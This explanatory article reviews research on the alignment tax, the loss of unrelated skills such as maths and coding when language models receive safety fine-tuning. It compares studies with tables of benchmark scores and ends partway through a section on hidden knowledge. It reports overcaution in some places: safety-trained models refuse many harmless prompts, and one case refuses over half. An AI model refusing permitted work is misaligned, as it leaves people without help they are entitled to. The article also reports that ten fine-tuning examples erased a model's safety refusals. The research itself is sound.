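# How Safety Fine-Tuning Erodes Unrelated Abilities in Language Models

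## What is safety fine-tuning, and what could it cost?

Safety fine-tuning is extra training that teaches a finished language model to refuse harmful requests, or to keep refusing when a user tries to get around its refusals with tricky wording (a "jailbreak"). The training examples are about bombs, fraud and stalking, but models often become worse at skills the examples don't involve, such as algebra or Python. Researchers usually call this loss the alignment tax, and it ranges from nothing measurable to near collapse.

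### Weights, loss and the training step

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The adjustable numbers in the formula are called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Subjects such as chemistry and French share weights, so a change made for one subject can affect the others.

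Training needs a measure of failure, the loss. For text it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.02, the loss is about 3.9; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, each entry recording how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A training step moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the step for a safety stage as

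θ ← θ − η · g_safe

where θ stands for all the weights, g_safe for the gradient of the loss on safety data, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Algebra appears nowhere in that line. The step lowers the loss on refusals, and whatever it does to the model's algebra is a side effect that nobody has asked the training to avoid.

### The order of training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing. The model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts, programming and much else. Instruction training then teaches it to answer requests instead of just continuing the text. Many newer models also go through reasoning training, which rewards them for working through a problem at length before answering. Safety training usually comes at or near the end.

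In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reproduced a simplified version of this order, which they took from the published account of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They trained existing reasoning models on 1,000 safety examples, going through the set five times. When the target answers were short refusals, training took ten minutes on eight data-centre processors.

Later training stages use much less computing than pretraining, even at a big laboratory. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that pretraining OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for the first round of fine-tuning and 60 for the reinforcement learning after it. A stage can use very little computing and still change every weight in the model.

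### What happens to one refusal

Refusal data consists of pairs, each containing a request and the answer the developer wants. For example, the request might be "How do I read my ex-wife's email without her knowing?" and the answer "I can't help with getting into someone else's account." Three training methods use these pairs differently.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to copy the answer word for word. The training step makes "I" more likely as the first word, then "can't" more likely after "I", and so on to the full stop. Even a model that would have refused anyway, using different words, incurs a loss and has its weights changed.

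Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs a second, worse answer to the same request, say a set of working instructions. Write Δ for how far the log-probability of an answer has risen since training began. The loss is then

−log σ( β · (Δ_refusal − Δ_instructions) )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a setting that the developer chooses. Only the gap between the two answers matters. Training can widen it by making the refusal more likely or by making the instructions less likely.

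In reinforcement learning there is no answer to copy. The model writes its own replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the well-rated ones more common, so a refusal of the email request gains ground if it scores better than the alternatives. Ouyang and colleagues built their scorer, the reward model, from human rankings. For each reply y to a request x they maximized

r(x, y) − β · log( π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )

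Here r is the reward, and π is the probability that the new or old model gives to the reply. The second term penalizes drift by lowering a reply's score when the new model gives it a much higher probability than the old model did.

Averaged over the new model's own replies, that log ratio is the KL divergence, the standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. A case with two outcomes is enough to see how it behaves. Say that a model, faced with some request, answers 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, and that after training it does each half the time. The divergence of the new model from the old is

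0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511

If training had moved the model only to 80% and 20%, the divergence would be 0.044, and with no change it would be zero. So a shift four times as large (40 points against 10) gives a divergence more than eleven times as large. The result also depends on the direction of the comparison. In the first case, the divergence of the old model from the new one is 0.368. Safety fine-tuning is meant to produce a large divergence on harmful requests, but it becomes a problem when the probabilities also move on unrelated requests, such as a geometry question.

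### Defining the tax

Sun and colleagues define the alignment tax by a subtraction:

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre; D_eval) − Φ(θ_safe; D_eval)

Φ is the score on D_eval, a set of general tests unrelated to safety. θ_pre and θ_safe are the model's weights before and after safety training. The tax is the score before safety training minus the score after, so a negative tax means the model improved.

The measured loss can depend a good deal on which model counts as "before." One of the models that Huang and colleagues used, s1.1-32B, scored 58.59% on a science test called GPQA. After training on short refusals it scored 35.35%, a drop of 23.24 points. But s1.1-32B was made by giving an ordinary model reasoning training, and that ordinary model had scored 40.40%. Measured from there, the loss would look like about 5 points, because the gain from reasoning training would hide most of the damage. The sensible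 baseline is the model immediately before safety fine-tuning.

Subtracting the scores also doesn't identify the cause of a drop. The model may have lost the ability, still have it but no longer show it, or be refusing the question.

The same handful of tests recurs throughout this research.

| Test | Task | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional law and medicine | Share correct; guessing earns about 25% |
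| GPQA | Multiple-choice science questions at PhD level | Share correct; guessing earns about 25% |
| AIME | Problems from a hard American school mathematics competition; a year's two papers hold 30 | Each answer is a whole number, right or wrong |
| MATH-500 | 500 competition mathematics problems, mostly easier than AIME's | Final answer right or wrong |
| HumanEval | 164 short Python functions to write from a description | A program runs the code against tests |
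| IFEval | Requests with checkable conditions, such as a minimum length or a forbidden word | A program checks each condition |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions with a single right answer | Correct, incorrect or not attempted |

Some of these tests are small, so their scores are noisy. On the 2024 AIME, s1.1-32B fell from 40.00% to 13.33% after refusal training, or from twelve problems solved to four. A single problem changes the score by more than three points. On GPQA, a model at 35% is only ten points above blind guessing, so its score has little room to fall if the model loses more ability.

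### Forgetting, from 1989 onwards

The idea that new training can wreck old skills is older than language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the seventeen single-digit sums that involve adding one, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the seventeen sums that involve adding two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within five rounds of practice on the twos, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. They were down to 1% after ten rounds and zero by the fifteenth. People also forget when they learn something similar, but gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the network's behaviour catastrophic interference, though catastrophic forgetting is now the more common name. They and Roger Ratcliff, who found the same thing in other networks, suspected that it happens because everything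 a network learns shares one set of weights, which is also what makes neural networks good at generalizing.

It is not obvious how much of this carries over to a large language model. The 1989 network had learned only seventeen sums. French also reports McRae and Hetherington's finding that, in domains with a lot of internal regularity, a network first trained on a random sample of the domain no longer suffered catastrophic interference, because new examples mostly resembled old ones. Language has plenty of regularity, and pretraining covers a vast sample of it, which is a reason to expect milder forgetting than in 1989. That reason is weaker for refusal data, where a thousand different requests may all get nearly the same short reply, unlike in ordinary text.

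### How the loss got its name

The phrase "alignment tax" came from a different discussion, about incentives. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces it to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is merely competent. In a comment on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), a post with the slides of a talk, the researcher Rohin Shah described the tax as "extra technical cost for safety". Some people still use the term this broadly. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page, on a forum where much of this discussion took place, includes developers' time and extra computing as well as lost performance. By that definition, six extra months spent building a safe model would be an alignment tax even if the model lost no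 points on any test.

Two papers from AI companies did much to establish the narrower meaning, points lost on tests. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic looked for such a tax and found little. They used a mild intervention, putting fourteen sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant before each request or, in some runs, training the model to act as though the conversations were there. With the conversations in place, small models wrote worse code on HumanEval, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion weights, wrote slightly better code. Models of every size scored slightly lower on Lambada, a word-prediction test. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, and the researchers warn that stronger interventions might still reduce performance.

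Ouyang and colleagues then reported a tax that was hard to miss. They trained GPT-3 on human demonstrations and afterwards by reinforcement learning, the recipe behind the InstructGPT models. People much preferred the results to plain GPT-3. On several standard tests, however, the largest model had gone backwards (all three scores run from 0 to 100):

| Test, without worked examples | GPT-3 | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
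|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 |
| DROP (reasoning over a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 |

Most of the loss on DROP appeared during SFT, while translation barely suffered until reinforcement learning. But the score on a test of whether one sentence follows from another rose from 56% to 70%. Mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss. Ouyang and colleagues cared about these losses for a similar reason to Christiano's, which is that they give people an incentive to use the more capable, unaligned model.

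InstructGPT's regressions are good evidence that training on human preferences can weaken a model's other skills. They don't show that learning to refuse has this effect, because InstructGPT's trainers put helpfulness first and let the model comply with harmful requests. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) provides more direct evidence from models trained only on harmful requests and safe responses, with every weight allowed to change. Both SFT and DPO made the models much harder to jailbreak, but both also caused severe losses in general performance.

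### The reverse effect

The alignment tax is distinct from the reverse effect, in which later training on another task weakens a model's safety. Huang and colleagues measured both in the same model. The model underlying s1.1-32B gave harmful answers to 16.7% of harmful questions before reasoning training and 60.4% after it. Refusal training then lowered the rate to 0.8% but weakened the model's reasoning, as already described. Forgetting may well contribute to both effects, with training on a new skill weakening an older one. But a finding that mathematics training weakens refusals is not evidence about how refusal training affects mathematical ability.

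The two problems do overlap when a developer tries to protect a model's refusals during later training. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares ordinary LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, with SafeLoRA, a variant meant to preserve safety. SafeLoRA made the Llama models in the study safer but consistently less accurate at the task they were fine-tuned on. The Qwen models did not follow that pattern, and one of them, fine-tuned on science questions, was both less accurate and less safe with SafeLoRA.

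## How much ability is lost, and when is none lost?

Safety fine-tuning can halve a reasoning model's test scores or leave them unchanged. Most of the large losses come from training a finished model on safety data alone. Losses are usually small when a few safety examples are mixed into a much larger set of ordinary tasks.

### Refusal training on finished reasoning models

Huang and colleagues, who coined the name "safety tax", studied the reasoning models s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (DeepSeek32B) and LIMO32B. All three started as the same ordinary model, Qwen-32B-instruct, but received different reasoning training. The team trained every weight of each model on one of two sets of 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers.

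In the first set, DirectRefusal, every answer is a refusal preceded by the same one-sentence reasoning, "I should not answer this question!" The second set is a sample of the harmful requests in SafeChain, a public dataset whose answers follow long reasoning about the request. In the sampled examples, that reasoning ends in a refusal. To measure safety, Huang and colleagues asked each model 1,000 unseen harmful questions and had a moderation model judge the replies. The harmful score is the percentage of replies it judged harmful.

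| s1.1-32B | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful replies, but they also halved the average score. On MATH-500, s1.1-32B fell from 91.6% to 48.8%. Qwen-32B-instruct, the model it was built from, had scored 65.2% before reasoning training, so s1.1-32B ended up worse at mathematics than its base model. SafeChain's longer answers lowered the average score by only about seven points, but the model still gave harmful replies to almost a third of the questions.

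Huang and colleagues tested the other two models only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered DeepSeek32B's accuracy from 55.56% to 40.40% and LIMO32B's from 49.49% to 34.85%, and their harmful scores fell to 6.3 and 1.2. With SafeChain, DeepSeek32B lost one point on GPQA, but its harmful score fell only from 50.7 to 42.1. LIMO32B lost eight points with SafeChain, and its harmful score rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5.

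LIMO32B lost ability without becoming safer. That is hard to reconcile with the trade-off between safety and ability that Huang and colleagues say seems "unavoidable" when safety training follows reasoning training. The safety training itself seems to cause the loss, whether or not it makes the model safer.

### Noise and training settings

The damage from DirectRefusal is far too large to be chance, but the seven-point average loss from SafeChain is less certain. The fall from 40% to 30% on AIME 2024 is only three problems, but AIME counts as much in the average as the 500 problems of MATH-500, so those three problems account for 3.3 of the 7.1 points. The loss is 21 problems on MATH-500 and 14 questions on GPQA, assuming the GPQA set has 198 questions, which fits the scores.

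A rough check is to compare each fall with its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. The MATH-500 fall is a little over twice its standard error, the GPQA fall is about 1.4 times its standard error, and the AIME fall is smaller than its standard error. Since all three scores fell, a real loss of a few points is still the most likely explanation. DeepSeek32B's one-point loss on GPQA amounts to two questions and could easily be due to chance.

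Huang and colleagues report no repeat runs, so their results don't show how much scores vary by chance. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports repeated runs of supervised fine-tuning with different random seeds, the numbers that control chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. Five runs of the model with 8 billion weights had average scores within 0.3 points of one another, while three runs of the 70-billion model ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. A difference of a point or two between single runs of a large model may therefore be due to chance.

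The training settings also matter. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.00005, and five passes through the data. Their rate was 10 to 25 times higher than those the Tülu developers chose after a search, which were 0.000005 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.000002 for the 70-billion one. The best rate depends on the data and the model, so this doesn't prove that Huang and colleagues' rate was too high. But without results from a lower learning rate or fewer passes, we can't tell how much of the 31-point loss was needed to lower the harmful score to 0.8. They also used only supervised fine-tuning, leaving open whether reinforcement learning would do the same harm.

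### The disagreement over SafeChain

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the SafeChain dataset, had reached a more favorable conclusion. It reported that two smaller reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family kept their abilities after training on the dataset.

| Test (% correct) | R1-7B before | R1-7B after | R1-8B before | R1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
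| GSM8K (school word problems) | 81.0 | 79.5 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 86.6 | 83.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | 39.0 | 63.4 | 45.1 | 54.9 |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | 38.9 | 49.7 | 28.3 | 29.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (harder coding problems) | 39.3 | 39.6 | 40.4 | 40.5 |

The experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues had little in common beyond the source of their data, although Huang and colleagues present their result as contradicting the other. Huang and colleagues in effect did safety-only training, using 1,000 SafeChain examples that were all harmful requests. Jiang and colleagues trained on a mixture, using all 40,000 examples, of which 22,112 are harmless requests. Their learning rate was also a fifth of the one Huang and colleagues used, and they made two passes through the data instead of five.

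The gains in the table are somewhat suspect. R1-8B went from solving five AIME problems to thirteen after training on data meant to teach safety. The HumanEval gains are also odd. When Jiang and colleagues trained R1-7B on the same 40,000 requests with answers written by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, its HumanEval score rose almost as much, to 62.2%, but its LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. A model that loses more than half its score on hard programming problems probably hasn't become better at programming. Its low starting score on HumanEval more likely reflects something else, such as the format of its answers. The SafeChain runs are therefore fairly summarized as showing little or no loss, rather than improvement.

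The gain in safety with SafeChain was also modest. On StrongReject, a set of requests that break a typical usage policy, R1-7B's share of safe replies rose from 36.4% to 53.4% with SafeChain, compared with 95.2% with the GPT-3.5 answers. SafeChain's small loss of ability is less impressive because the model still gave unsafe replies to nearly half the requests.

### More typical losses in reasoning models

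In a broader comparison, *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied five existing training methods to three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights. They averaged each model's scores on AIME, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval and MMLU before and after training. The average rose by 0.1 points in one of the fifteen cases and fell in the rest, with a median loss of 2.0 points and a maximum of 9.0.

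Their own method, which trains on safety and reasoning problems together, kept the average scores of all three models within 1.5 points of where they started. But a model can keep a steady average and still lose ability on one test. The 7-billion-weight model fell from 39.76% to 33.73% on LiveCodeBench, while its other four scores held steady or rose slightly. Sun, Liu and colleagues also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and its MMLU score fell from 86.63% to 85.29%.

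*ReSI* (2026) tested a different method, recursive safety improvement, on four models and reports similarly small changes in three of them. In those three, GPQA scores held or rose, and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, changed by between −0.9 and +2.3 points. The fourth model, Ministral, lost more on reasoning and knowledge. IFEval scores fell by 1.3 to 2.1 points in all four models. These were single runs, so any one of these drops could be noise, but noise is less likely to explain a drop in all four.

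Losses were much larger in other experiments. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell 22.6 points when it was trained on safety answers from a model of another family. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), one method of training against jailbreaks reduced gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to single-digit scores on GPQA, IFEval and MATH-500. Its GPQA score was well below what blind guessing would get, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

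Given how widely these results vary, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable. That advice seems right, and it applies equally to assuming that there will be no loss.

### Safety examples mixed into ordinary training

A developer can also include safety examples while the model is still learning to follow instructions. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* with LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model from Meta. They trained it on 20,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples was enough to make the model's replies substantially less harmful.

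The general scores barely changed. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the model trained without safety examples scored 77.16%, and the six versions trained with them scored between 76.88% and 77.25%. On OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, the model scored 34.8% without safety examples and between 34.2% and 35.2% with them. Scores on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, stayed within about a third of a percentage point of 79.65%. None of the three scores declined steadily as the number of safety examples grew. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B gave similar results.

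This is good evidence that a small amount of safety data need not harm basic reading and common sense, but weaker evidence about mathematics or programming, which Bianchi and colleagues didn't test. The 2023 model LLaMA 7B also had very different skills from a reasoning model that works through a long proof, where one mistake can ruin the answer. However, with 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B showed exaggerated caution on more than half of a set of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds. Bianchi and colleagues expect that still more safety data would eventually damage general performance too.

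The Tülu developers ran a similar but much larger test that included mathematics and code. Their supervised fine-tuning used 939,344 prompts, about 12% of them from safety datasets. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model once on all the data and once without the safety datasets.

| Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | With safety data | Without |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 76.9 |
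| MATH (competition problems) | 31.5 | 32.6 |
| HumanEval (ten attempts per problem) | 86.2 | 84.5 |
| DROP (reasoning over a passage) | 61.3 | 59.4 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 74.7 |

Adding safety data raised the safety score by 18 points, and the average of the eleven other tests was 57.1 with it and 56.5 without. Mathematics was about a point worse and code nearly two points better, but differences of that size on single tests may well be chance. *Tulu 3* describes the safety data as "generally orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that adding it hardly affected other skills. Bianchi and colleagues mention a similar finding in Meta's report on Llama 2, where safety data did not noticeably reduce helpfulness as long as there was also enough helpfulness data.

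### Before and after at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two older reports from large developers also found little or no loss, though neither isolates safety training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) compared pretrained models with the same models after training on human preferences, some about helpfulness and some about avoiding harm. Small models lost ability across a range of tests, which the paper calls "severe 'alignment taxes'". The models with 13 and 52 billion weights did better than before on questions without worked examples, and about the same on questions with them.

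Programming followed the same pattern. Bai and colleagues first trained models on Python code and then applied their usual preference training, which contained almost no code. The small models got worse on the HumanEval coding test and the large ones improved. The gain was modest, and adding a couple of code examples to the original model's prompt raised scores slightly more. So the preference training may have helped the large models show skills they already had.

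OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's scores on multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The average rose from 73.7% to 74.0%, but scores on individual exams changed more. The SAT mathematics score fell from 91.4% to 86.2% and the SAT writing score from 90.9% to 84.1%, while the score on the quantitative section of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%. OpenAI left out free-response questions because a model is bad at following instructions before this training, which would have exaggerated the trained model's advantage.

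Both companies measured the combined effect of training a model to be helpful and training it to refuse. Helpfulness training can raise test scores, which could hide a loss from refusal training. The Tülu comparison is more informative because only the safety data changed. None of the three developers' comparisons involves a model with long reasoning training, and those models show the worst losses in this section.

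### What separates large losses from small ones

The experiments differ in several ways at once. In the table, the starting model shows whether safety training was a separate last stage (on a finished model) or part of general instruction training (on one that had only been pretrained).

| Training run | Starting model | Examples | Safety share | Learning rate | Loss of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
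| DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B | Finished | 1,000 | All harmful requests | 0.00005 | 31 points |
| SafeChain, R1-7B and R1-8B | Finished | 40,000 | 45% harmful requests | 0.00001 | Little or none |
| Alpaca plus safety, LLaMA 7B | Pretrained | 20,100 to 22,000 | 0.5% to 9% | 0.0001 (LoRA) | None seen |
| Tülu 3 8B | Pretrained | 939,344 | 12% | 0.000005 | None seen |

The most consistent difference is the mix of training data. When every example is a refusal, the loss doesn't penalize a step that damages algebra. When most examples are ordinary tasks, many such steps raise the loss, and later steps tend to correct them. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested this by leaving out the general reasoning data when training their 7-billion-parameter model. MATH-500 fell from 93.06% to 90.60% and LiveCodeBench from 33.73% to 30.13%. Both drops are small, and the method's other protections stayed in place.

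Mixing in harmless requests does not always prevent the loss, however. Training on the GPT-3.5 version of the SafeChain data, which contained exactly the same harmless requests, still lowered R1-7B's LiveCodeBench score by 25 points. The answers have to exercise the skills the developer wants to keep, and short replies from an older model evidently didn't. Researchers treat safety-only training as an extreme case. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), for example, uses an even split of safety and general prompts by default and keeps a safety-only set as a stress test.

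It is harder to say how much the timing matters. If safety training is a separate last stage, no later training repairs the damage. But the runs on pretrained models in the table also had by far the smallest share of safety data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of timing and share. The baselines also differ. Huang and colleagues measured what a finished model lost, while Bianchi and colleagues and the Tülu developers measured how much better a model would have been without the safety data.

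The size of the update also matters, and the number of examples doesn't predict it well. Over five passes, s1.1-32B processed 5,000 examples and lost half its average score, while R1-7B processed 80,000 over two passes and lost little. How far the weights move also depends on the learning rate, the number of steps, how much the training answers differ from the model's usual ones, and how many weights can change. Bianchi and colleagues used a very small LoRA correction, with about two million adjustable numbers for a model of nearly seven billion weights. This is why LoRA's high learning rate in the table isn't comparable with the others, and it may partly explain why they found no loss.

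Model size is the least settled of these factors. Bai and colleagues found that larger models were less likely to lose ability, and they cite earlier work in which larger models were less prone to catastrophic forgetting. They caution that their feedback data came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited the large models best, and that their multiple-choice format tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

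Large models can lose ability too, as s1.1-32B did after training on a thousand refusals. In the comparison by Sun, Liu and colleagues, Alpha-Align lowered scores by 2.0 points at 1.5 billion weights, 5.6 at 7 billion and 9.0 at 14 billion. The loss grew with size, which is the opposite of the Anthropic pattern. Another method, GRPO, lowered scores by 1.7, 3.8 and 0.9 points, with no clear trend. Part of the explanation may be that small models have less ability to lose. The 1.5-billion model solved only 13% of the LiveCodeBench problems before any safety training.

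## Is the ability erased, hidden or refused?

Safety fine-tuning can lower a test score in three ways. It may erase an ability, removing what the task needs from the weights. It may hide the ability, which stays in the weights but no longer appears in response to ordinary prompts. Or it may make the model refuse questions it could still answer. All three leave the user without a correct answer, but a developer needs to know which one occurred, because a badly aimed refusal is much easier to correct than a loss of knowledge. Sun and colleagues treat the alignment tax mainly as forgetting, but accept that badly calibrated refusals and the sensitivity of benchmarks can also contribute to it.

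### Scores below blind guessing

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* reports the most extreme scores. Three finished models received safety-only training on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts, and the MMLU scores of two fell almost to zero.

| Model (% correct) | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 54.5 | 45.8 | 68.6 |
| after SFT | 9.3 | 32.6 | 66.3 |
| after DPO | 11.8 | 45.8 | 67.4 |
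| Mistral-7B, before | 56.8 | 10.0 | 40.2 |
| after SFT | 6.3 | 0.4 | 39.0 |
| after DPO | 0.2 | 0.6 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 70.4 | 71.2 | 80.9 |
| after SFT | 67.2 | 60.4 | 79.7 |
| after DPO | 70.0 | 66.4 | 80.6 |

Lost knowledge alone can't explain Llama's 9.3%, because blind guessing among MMLU's four options earns about 25%. Over 14,042 questions, luck would rarely move that by as much as a point. The score is a product:

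score = p × a

where p is the share of questions that get an answer the marking program accepts, and a is the accuracy on those questions. Even guessing makes a about 25%, so p can be at most 9.3 / 25, or 37%. Llama therefore gave no acceptable answer to at least 63% of the questions. If it was still right 54.5% of the time when it did answer, p was about 17% and the model had lost no knowledge at all. The score fits either extreme and anything in between.

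The researchers read some of the replies and found that these models often refused harmless instructions. But an answer also had to start with the correct option to count, so a reply that opened with a polite sentence could score zero even if it then named the right letter. In one multiple-choice example the researchers show, the DPO-trained Llama chose the wrong answer and ignored the required format. They don't report how many of the missing answers were refusals and how many were in the wrong format.

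Two other results suggest that format mattered a good deal. When the researchers added 12,000 general examples to the safety data for SFT, Llama's MMLU score rose to 63.4%, nine points above its starting score. That many examples are unlikely to teach so much about 57 subjects, so the original Llama was probably already losing points because of format. In another experiment, they used DPO to train Llama on the jailbreak examples in three successive batches instead of all at once. The final model was nearly as hard to jailbreak as the one trained in a single run, but it scored 44.7% on MMLU instead of 11.8%. A 33-point difference caused by the training schedule probably reflects how the model answers more than what it knows.

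Qwen is a more worrying case. Its MMLU score fell by only three points after SFT, so it was clearly still answering multiple-choice questions in an acceptable form, but its MATH-500 score fell by almost eleven. Widespread refusal is a less likely explanation for that drop, and the model may have become worse at mathematics. Too high a learning rate is also an unlikely cause, since the researchers used a fiftieth of the rate that Huang and colleagues did.

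### Counting refusals of harmless requests

Safety-only training can produce many unwanted refusals. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained two models, with 8 billion and 3 billion weights, on adversarial prompts alone. Training raised the larger model's refusal rate on plain harmless prompts from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%, and the smaller model's from 5.1% to between 44% and 55%. Both models refused most harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks. A control run to test for general side effects of LoRA training changed the refusal rate on plain prompts by at most one percentage point, so the adversarial data caused the increase.

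A model that refused a random third of test questions would score about a third lower even if it had lost no ability. That drop is larger than the alignment tax many studies report. Refusals may be much rarer on a mathematics test, though, because an algebra problem looks less like an attack than many everyday requests do.

Benchmarks can also miss refusals. Bianchi and colleagues found flat scores on their three general tests even in a model that had become overcautious. They ran the tests with a standard program, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which normally scores tests like these by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers. The model writes nothing during this process, so it cannot refuse.

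### Spurious forgetting

A hidden ability is harder to spot than a refusal because the model still answers, but incorrectly. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) calls this spurious forgetting, where performance drops although the model still has the knowledge.

Their first example is the reverse of the alignment tax, because fine-tuning eroded the model's safety training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity, and its safety score on a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to zero. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with the original model's refusals, and the score returned to about 99%. Ten examples could hardly have replaced all of the original safety training, so most of what the model had learned must have survived. But refusing is unusually easy to restore,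 because one stock reply suits almost any harmful request.

Facts are a harder test, because each one needs its own answer. Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and a university. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of them, then on answering questions about the same people, and finally on questions about 20,000 new people.

Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within the first 150 steps of that last stage, which lasted 62,500 steps. To test what the model still knew, the researchers took copies of it at many points during training. They trained each copy for one pass through half of the old questions, then tested it on the other half. Knowing one invented person's birthday doesn't help a model guess another's, so this extra training couldn't supply the missing answers. Copies taken during the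 first 150 steps still scored close to 100%, and the copy from the end scored 96%. Without the extra training, the final model answered at most about 20% of the old questions correctly, so it had kept nearly all of the knowledge it appeared to have forgotten.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. The first 150 steps changed the weights in much the same directions as the earlier question-and-answer training, and apparently undid it. The layers nearest the input were especially important. When the researchers froze them during the last stage, final accuracy on the old questions was 44% instead of 11%.

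### What hides the old facts

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, looked for the mechanism. They trained a small language model on facts about two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each attribute, they randomly gave half the possible answers to A and the other half to B, so nobody in A shared a birthplace or employer with anybody in B. Then they fine-tuned the model on facts about 500 new people.

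When the new people's answers came from both halves, the model slowly forgot facts about both groups. When the answers came only from B's half, recall of the facts about A collapsed to 12%. It then partly recovered, although the model never saw those facts again, before slowly declining. Even at the lowest point, the right answer ranked first among the answers in A's half for 86% of the facts. The model could still match A's cities to the right people, but it now ranked B's cities above all of A's.

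To test this explanation, Palit and colleagues split the change in the model's output scores, z, for each old fact a after t steps of fine-tuning:

z_a(t) − z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)

Here c is the average change across all of A's facts about the same attribute, and v is the rest of the change for each fact. Subtracting c removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. So a shift common to all the old facts hides them, while changes specific to each fact gradually erase them. The shift helps early in fine-tuning, when the model has learned which half the new answers come from but not which answer belongs to whom. Once the model has learned the individual answers, the shift interferes and training partly reverses it.

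They then tracked how well OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with about a billion weights, recalled 422 real facts. It recalled 87% of them at the start. They trained it on facts about invented people in one run and on real products and their manufacturers in another. At various points, they removed the strongest single direction from the change in each weight matrix and tested the model again.

| New facts | Training step | Old facts recalled | Recalled after removal |
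|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% |

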